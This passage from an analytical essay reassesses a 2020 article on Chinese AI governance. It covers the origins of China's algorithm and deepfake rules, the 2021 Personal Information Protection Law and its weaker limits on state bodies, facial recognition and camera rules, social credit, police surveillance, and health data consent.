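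The Carnegie Endowment argues that the delay fits a pattern in which Chinese leaders tighten control over AI when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel weak. It divides policy since 2017 into four eras. After the permissive "Go-Go Era" came a "Crackdown Era" from 2020 to late 2022, when the economy rebounded and many in the Party believed that China had caught up with the United States. ChatGPT ended that confidence just as growth slumped. In the "Catch-Up Era" that followed, officials postponed a comprehensive law and amended existing rules instead. A "Crossroads Era" began in early 2025, when DeepSeek's success restored confidence but the economy remained weak.

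This account fits the softening of the generative AI rules well. But it rests on only four periods, and in two of them confidence and growth rose or fell together, so it is hard to tell which drove policy. The first period is also harder to fit, because growth was steady at around 6.5% while officials still thought China was behind. The evidence since 2025 is mixed. Regulators introduced labels and ethics review, but they filled the ethics measures with support for companies, and the law has still not been passed.

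### Information control

Roberts and colleagues do not name the CAC in their main text, and they do not treat control of information as a motive for regulating AI. They mention free speech only in passing, when they warn that officials could use social credit blacklists to punish it. This is the article's largest gap, since the CAC led the drafting of the first binding AI rules and focused them on online content.

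Sheehan traces the rules on recommendation algorithms to Toutiao, a news app from ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok. By 2016 it was China's most popular news app, and an algorithm chose the stories each reader saw. That December ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the app had no need for an editor-in-chief and should not push values on its users. The Party's flagship newspaper, *People's Daily*, replied within days that an age of algorithms needed editors even more, and in September 2017 its website published attacks on recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Toutiao had real problems with vulgar content and misleading medical advertisements, but Sheehan thinks the main issue was political, because an algorithm now chose which stories to feature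 and the Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for that choice.

The rules on deep synthesis began as a response to face-swapping. In February 2019 an internet user put one actress's face on another's body in a clip from a 1994 television drama, and the video spread quickly. Two months later a legislative committee proposed a ban on faking a person's likeness with information technology. The face-swapping app Zao caused a second outcry that August. In November the CAC and two other bodies banned the use of deep learning to spread fake news and required labels on false audio and video. In December the CAC told platforms to use their algorithms to present "positive" content. It then expanded both sets of duties in the rules of 2021 and 2022.

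The newspaper campaign, the download ban and both regulations of late 2019 were public by spring 2020. The regulations were binding, although they covered online content in general. Roberts and colleagues were still adding sources that spring, and they even discussed privacy standards from TC260, a standards committee with links to the CAC.

Other developments came too late for Roberts and colleagues to cover. The Party's Central Committee put recommendation algorithms and deepfakes on its list of legal tasks only in December 2020. The Carnegie Endowment describes the CAC's role in AI policy before 2020 as "marginal", and Sheehan had the advantage of working backwards from the finished rules. The term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the rules on recommendation algorithms, so a researcher looking for AI policy could easily have missed their origins. Roberts and colleagues could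 not fairly be expected to foresee rules for chatbots, but they could have included information control among the government's motives. They probably left it out because they organised the article around the 2017 plan, which the science ministry coordinated and which has no heading for online content.

Because of this omission, the paper also misses good examples of rules that serve both ethics and the state's interests. A label on a faked video protects the person in it and also helps the state police what circulates. Ethics review serves both purposes too. CSET, a Georgetown research centre, explains in a note to its translation of the draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* that reviewers must confirm that a technology does not "undermine the Communist Party-led social order".

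### Culture as an explanation

Roberts and colleagues tentatively expected Chinese principles to favour the community over individual rights, echoing earlier discussions of Confucian ethics. The documents available to them gave this view only limited support, since the 2019 principles include human rights and privacy.

The binding rules fit the guess even less well. They give users individual rights against companies, including the right to switch off recommendations, delete the tags used to profile them, and ask for an explanation when an algorithm seriously affects their interests. The rules also make collective demands, such as conformity with "mainstream value orientations", but these continue the Party's long-standing control of the media, so Confucian ethics is not needed to explain them.

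Sheehan also traces part of the rules to particular people and events. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation into food delivery workers, who were running red lights to meet deadlines set by algorithms. It drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists and caused a public outcry. Less than a year later the CAC included protection for such workers in its draft rules, and advisers on the draft told Sheehan that the article was the reason. Meanwhile, the police continued to detain workers who organised strikes.

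Tencent influenced the rules on AI-made media. In May 2020 its research institute argued that "deepfake" was an unfair name for a useful technology and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The CAC adopted the term but defined it more broadly, to include AI-written text, so Tencent may have helped bring about wider regulation than it wanted.

Regulators and journalists borrowed from abroad too. Almost every early article on deepfakes in Chinese state media cited American research. One expert whom the CAC consulted pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms used by city agencies. That directory may have inspired the Chinese registry, although a Chinese law professor had proposed a registry in 2016. Unlike New York's directory, the Chinese registry covers private companies' algorithms rather than the government's, a difference that has more to do with political power than with culture.

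Sheehan studied the rules, not the 2019 principles, but MERICS found a similar mix of companies, academics and officials behind Chinese AI ethics in general. Culture may still influence what the public finds outrageous or which arguments officials use. But culture was much less useful for predicting what China would require than knowing which agency was writing the rules and what had recently angered the public.

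### Leading the world in norms

According to Sheehan, China was the first country to introduce detailed, binding rules for some of the most common uses of AI. Being first does not show that China leads other countries, and his evidence is mostly of China adopting ideas from abroad. Showing that it leads would require examples of other governments copying its registry or its labels.

China has become much more active in AI diplomacy since the article came out. In October 2023 the government published a Global AI Governance Initiative, and weeks later its representatives attended Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Talks with the United States in Geneva in May 2024 stalled, partly because the Americans had sent technical experts to discuss safety, while the Chinese had sent mostly diplomats, who had other priorities. In early 2025 China launched an association that describes itself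 as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes.

Technical standards may be more effective, since companies often have to follow them to sell abroad. The 2026 ethics measures include support for international standards on AI ethics, and SESEC expects more Chinese participation in the expert negotiations over them.

China is also helping to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Its legislature ratified the founding agreement on 6 November 2026, People's Daily reported. In July, China Daily's *China's AI governance plans hailed amid rising global regulatory challenges* (2026) presented the country's initiatives as a significant contribution to fairer global governance. China Daily is a state newspaper, so the article is better evidence of what Beijing wants than of how others see it. The organisation's influence will depend on which countries join and whether they change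 their own rules as a result.

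## Privacy, social credit and health data

Most of China's binding AI rules restrict companies. Roberts and colleagues argued that its privacy rules similarly protected people as consumers but not as citizens.

### The argument in 2020

Roberts and colleagues had good evidence that Chinese people care about privacy. When Robin Li, a co-founder of Baidu, said in 2018 that they were often willing to trade it for convenience, social media users attacked him. The state broadcaster also criticized him. According to *Authoritarian Privacy*, Jia's (2024) study of Chinese privacy law, it replied a day later that users were forced to give up their privacy to take part in digital life. In one survey, 54% of respondents called the problem of data breaches "severe", and in another, 85% had experienced a leak.

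The main privacy document at the time was the Personal Information Security Specification, a national standard that took effect in May 2018. It gave detailed guidelines on consent and on collecting, using and sharing personal data, according to DigiChina's *China’s Personal Information Security Specification* (2019). Its definition of sensitive information was broad enough to include data that could harm a person's reputation, and one commentator thought parts of it stricter than the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The standard was voluntary, but it filled in the details of the Cybersecurity Law, which regulators could enforce. Companies could also seek certification for their privacy measures, as Alipay and Tencent Cloud did.

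Roberts, Cowls and others put more weight on the exemptions and the courts. In China, an organisation could collect data without consent for security, health or "significant public interests". The GDPR's exemption is vague too, but European courts can interpret the law and review what governments do under it, while Chinese courts are supervised by the legislature and, in practice, the Party. A vague exemption is therefore much more useful to a government that courts will not overrule. This is why they predicted that China was unlikely to codify protections against government intrusion soon.

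### What the 2021 law changed

That forecast proved wrong within fifteen months. In August 2021 the legislature's standing committee passed the Personal Information Protection Law, available in English in DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021). The law applies to state bodies as well as companies. State bodies must act within their legal powers and may not handle more personal information than their duties require.

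Some earlier provisions also applied to the state. In 2012 the legislature banned state agencies from leaking or selling personal information, and the Civil Code, passed eleven days after the journal accepted the article, requires them to keep it confidential. But these provisions deal with careless or corrupt handling of data the state already holds. The 2021 law also limits what state bodies may collect, though it is much more lenient with them than with companies.

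| | Companies | State bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Usually necessary, with exceptions such as contracts, staff management and emergencies | Unnecessary when they need the data for their statutory duties |
| Telling people | Required, unless laws or administrative regulations call for secrecy or waive notice | Also unnecessary if notice would impede their duties |
| Serious violations | Fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue | An order to correct the problem, and sanctions for the officials responsible |

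The exemption from notice is probably the most important one. Jamie Horsley, a specialist in Chinese law, examined the draft in DigiChina's *How will China’s Privacy Law Apply to the Chinese State?* (2021) and presumed that the exemption would cover national security and law enforcement. She called the draft's application to all state bodies "largely aspirational". The draft barred state bodies from passing personal information to each other without consent, unless a law authorised it. The final law's section on state bodies has no such ban. The law's general articles on sharing data require consent, but a state body can share data without it if it needs to do so to carry out its duties.

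The EU also allows gentler penalties for public bodies. The GDPR lets each member state decide whether to fine its own public authorities, and a separate directive covers the police. The larger difference is still who can hold the government to the rules, as Roberts and colleagues identified. EU countries have independent data protection authorities, whereas China divides the work among several government departments, according to IAPP's *Top 5 operational impacts of China’s PIPL*. When a state body breaks the law, either one of these departments or the body's own superiors must order it to correct the problem.

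### How the law works against state bodies

Chinese prosecutors can sue government agencies over personal data. They filed 147 public interest cases on personal information in 2019 and 5,188 in the first nine months of 2022, according to a state news outlet that Jia cites, though these totals include cases against companies and individuals. Before suing an agency, prosecutors send it a "suggestion" that it follow the law, and the agencies complied in all the model cases that prosecutors published in April 2021.

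Most of those agencies had failed to supervise somebody else, such as a tutoring company that leaked data. A few had mishandled data themselves. For example, a county agricultural bureau in Jiangxi province published a list of subsidies online that included the bank accounts, identity numbers and addresses of more than a thousand farmers. Jia finds that the authorities commonly discipline state bodies for this sort of careless publication, not for intrusive surveillance.

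People who sue the state themselves have little chance. Horsley wrote in 2021 that challenges to government agencies seldom succeed in court, and that judges are reluctant to hear national security cases. In August 2023 Jia searched the national database of court decisions for the new law and found 165 entries, only one of which was an administrative case. The database is incomplete, so this doesn't measure how often people sue, but the results give no evidence that the law has opened the courts to complaints about surveillance. In April 2023 Beijing's high court refused to reopen a case against a neighbourhood residents' committee, reasoning that the Civil Code imposes no liability on those who handle personal information to protect the public interest.

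One episode fits the article's account less well. Gansu and Inner Mongolia had allowed traffic police to search drivers' phones after an accident. In 2019 an office of the national legislature found that this violated citizens' constitutional "freedom and privacy of correspondence", and both regions dropped the power. The press reported the decision that March, while Roberts and colleagues were gathering sources. The decision shows that central officials were already willing to restrain the police on privacy grounds, at least in the case of local police investigating traffic accidents.

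Jia attributes the pattern to the Party's need for public support. Central leaders use privacy law to present themselves as guardians against criminals, greedy companies and sloppy local officials, which also softens criticism of their own surveillance. Roberts and colleagues saw an apparent contradiction between China's privacy rules and projects such as social credit that need large amounts of personal data, but in Jia's account the rules help to sustain the surveillance. Jia's account also explains why the government wrote a law that covers its own agencies, which the consumer reading cannot explain.

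Much of Jia's evidence comes from cases and commentaries that state bodies chose to publish. These show how leaders want the public to see privacy law, but not whether the public is persuaded. Jia also cites a survey in which 52% of Chinese respondents supported government surveillance, compared with 47% in Britain, 40% in Germany and 38% in the United States. This modestly supports the article's suggestion that the bargain seems more acceptable in China, although people there may be less willing to criticise the government in a survey.

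The article's contrast is still mostly right about enforcement. In 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi $1.2 billion for violations that included illegally collecting 107 million pieces of passengers' facial data. Recent campaigns on AI have also targeted service providers, according to IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy* (2025). Samm Sacks, whose earlier work Roberts and colleagues cite for the contrast, notes that outside observers still see a "split identity" (Jia and Sacks, in *What's Behind China's Laws to Protect Privacy?*).

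### Cameras and facial recognition

Two sets of rules from 2025 apply this division to cameras. The State Council's regulation on public security cameras took effect in April. Only local governments may install cameras on main roads and squares, and only whoever runs a place such as a shopping centre, school or station may install them there. Nobody may put cameras in hotel rooms, dormitory rooms, toilets or changing rooms. Camera operators must put up signs, register their systems with the police and log who looks at the footage. State bodies may use the recordings only as far as their legal duties require.

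The police supervise all this, including their own use of the system, and the regulation does not provide for an independent body to check them. A company that installs a camera illegally and refuses to remove it faces a fine of up to 20,000 yuan. When police officers abuse the system, a higher police authority or another competent department orders them to stop and disciplines those responsible. Serious abuse can lead to prosecution.

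The CAC and the police ministry jointly issued the facial recognition rules, which took effect in June 2025 and are translated in CSET's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025). Organisations may not make a face scan the only way to prove identity if another method would work. They must normally keep the data on the scanning device and not send it over the internet. Once they hold face data on 100,000 people, they must register with the CAC's provincial office or a higher one. Facial recognition in public places must be necessary for public security.

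These are real gains for customers and tenants. They respond to years of public complaints, including a lawsuit that a visitor won over face scans at a Hangzhou safari park. But other laws or state regulations can override several of the duties, and the rules do not apply to research or to training algorithms. The rules also encourage organisations to check identities through the national population database and the state's online identity service, so that they store less facial data themselves. This reduces the risk of a leak from a company, but gives the state a larger role in holding identity data.

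### Social credit

The article was more cautious about social credit than most Western reporting of the time. Roberts and colleagues explained that social credit was a mostly unconnected set of national blacklists, local government schemes and company initiatives, with no single score, and that some local trials used little more than pen and paper. They objected on ethical grounds that Fuzhou scored residents partly on how "hard-working" they were, and that companies had begun to exclude blacklisted people from services such as flights.

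Roberts and colleagues nevertheless thought social credit was likely to be the focus of AI in Chinese governance, because the government had set ambitious targets and a lot of data was available. Most people in cities paid by phone, and internet accounts were tied to real names.

In January 2021 Horsley still described social credit as an "evolving, fragmented" system in which government departments shared and published records such as fines, court orders and professional licences. Policy documents rather than laws governed most of it. In December 2020 the State Council issued guidance telling officials to collect only what was lawful and necessary, and to disclose personal credit information only with consent or on a legal basis. The state planning agency published a draft social credit law in November 2022. In March 2025, more than ten years after the 2014 outline, the central offices of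 the Party and the State Council issued new guidelines for improving the system.

Little of this depends on AI, though local governments may well use it in parts of their schemes. To stop a debtor from buying a plane ticket, officials need only a court judgment, an identity number and a shared database. The system can be just as ordinary under the 2021 privacy law, which requires regulators to record a company's violations in its credit file and publish them. Roberts and colleagues were right that social credit would remain a government priority, but probably wrong that it would be the centre of AI-enabled governance.

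### Policing and Xinjiang

Roberts and colleagues had better evidence of AI in governance from policing. They reported that about half of the world's smart cities were in China and that most of the money spent on them went into surveillance technology, including facial recognition. In Xinjiang, the authorities also used phone apps to track Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority whom the government portrayed as potential terrorists or dissidents. Roberts and colleagues then moved from these examples to their forecast about social credit, although police surveillance and social credit work differently and have different purposes.

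Police surveillance has remained a major use of AI in China. Wang's *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026) describes extensive use of data and algorithms to police minority communities. She cites a December 2025 report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which found that China was using language models for minority languages to deepen surveillance of ethnic minorities at home and abroad. Roberts and colleagues could not have foreseen this use of language models, but they had correctly pointed to the police.

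People on a list of court debtors can usually find out that they are on it, and the Civil Code gives people the right to have mistakes in their credit information corrected. But the police don't have to tell people about data collection if this would interfere with police work, so people they track may never know.

### Health data and consent

Roberts and colleagues argued that Chinese health policy puts population health before individual consent. Government documents described medical data as a national resource, and loose rules on sharing made it easy to pool. The paper's main example was WeDoctor, a health company backed by Tencent. It was one of 130 companies that signed agreements with local governments to give rural residents free check-ups, which included blood and urine tests, blood pressure readings and ECGs. WeDoctor automatically linked the results to a personal identification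 number, without asking for consent, and used them to train its AI products.

One of these products suggested diagnoses and treatments to village doctors, using a database of more than 5,000 symptoms and 2,000 diseases. The villagers could benefit from this use of their data, as China had only about 1.8 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 3.4. But they had no say in the exchange, and WeDoctor also benefited.

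The 2021 privacy law would require WeDoctor to change its approach. Health data now counts as sensitive, so a company must explain why it needs the data and obtain separate consent. It must ask again before using the data for a new purpose. The listed exceptions to the consent requirement do not include training a commercial product. The law does not cover fully anonymised data, and Roberts and colleagues note that practices like WeDoctor's do involve anonymisation. But a company is still handling personal data when it collects test results under a person's identification number.

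Consent protects people much less when the government wants their data, because the law doesn't require it for public health emergencies or official duties. In a case Jia describes, a woman in Shandong asked a pharmacy to delete her personal information. A court ruled against her because local pandemic rules did not allow the pharmacy to delete it.

### Three fears about medicine

Roberts and colleagues feared that only people who could pay would see a human doctor. They pointed to Ping An Good Doctor's "one-minute clinics", unstaffed booths that gave automated diagnoses. As many as 1,000 of these already existed. China has since restricted such services. In 2022 the National Health Commission issued rules for online care that forbid AI software to take a doctor's place and ban automatically generated prescriptions. But the rules don't increase the number of doctors. A poor patient might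 still get a hurried doctor who approves whatever the software suggests, while a richer one pays for a proper conversation. Testing this fear would require comparing how much time doctors spend with rich and poor patients.

Roberts, Cowls and others also worried that the state would use health data for social control, perhaps through devices that help old people live at home or through campaigns against obesity and diabetes. During the pandemic, phone apps gave each person a coloured health code, and a red code could prevent them from travelling or entering buildings. In the clearest abuse, officials in the city of Zhengzhou turned the codes of more than 1,300 bank customers red in June 2022, although the customers posed no health risk. Many of them had been trying to recover savings frozen in local banks, and some had planned to protest. The city disciplined five officials after a public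 outcry.

The fear was justified, although the abuse happened in a different way than expected and didn't need sophisticated AI. The case also shows the risk of relying on written rules. In February 2020 the CAC had already banned the use of personal data from epidemic control for any other purpose, but officials in Zhengzhou misused it anyway. Their punishment fits Jia's account, in which central leaders side with the public against local abuses.

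The forecast that Beijing might relax its position on gene editing has so far been wrong. In November 2018 the researcher He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of babies to protect them from HIV. The government condemned him, and in December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison. Roberts and colleagues did not mention the sentence. Since March 2021 a stricter law has made it a crime to implant a gene-edited human embryo in a person or an animal if the circumstances are serious, with a maximum sentence of seven years. The science ministry's ethical guidelines of July 2024 also rule out clinical research on heritable gene editing for now, though they allow laboratory research on embryos under strict conditions.
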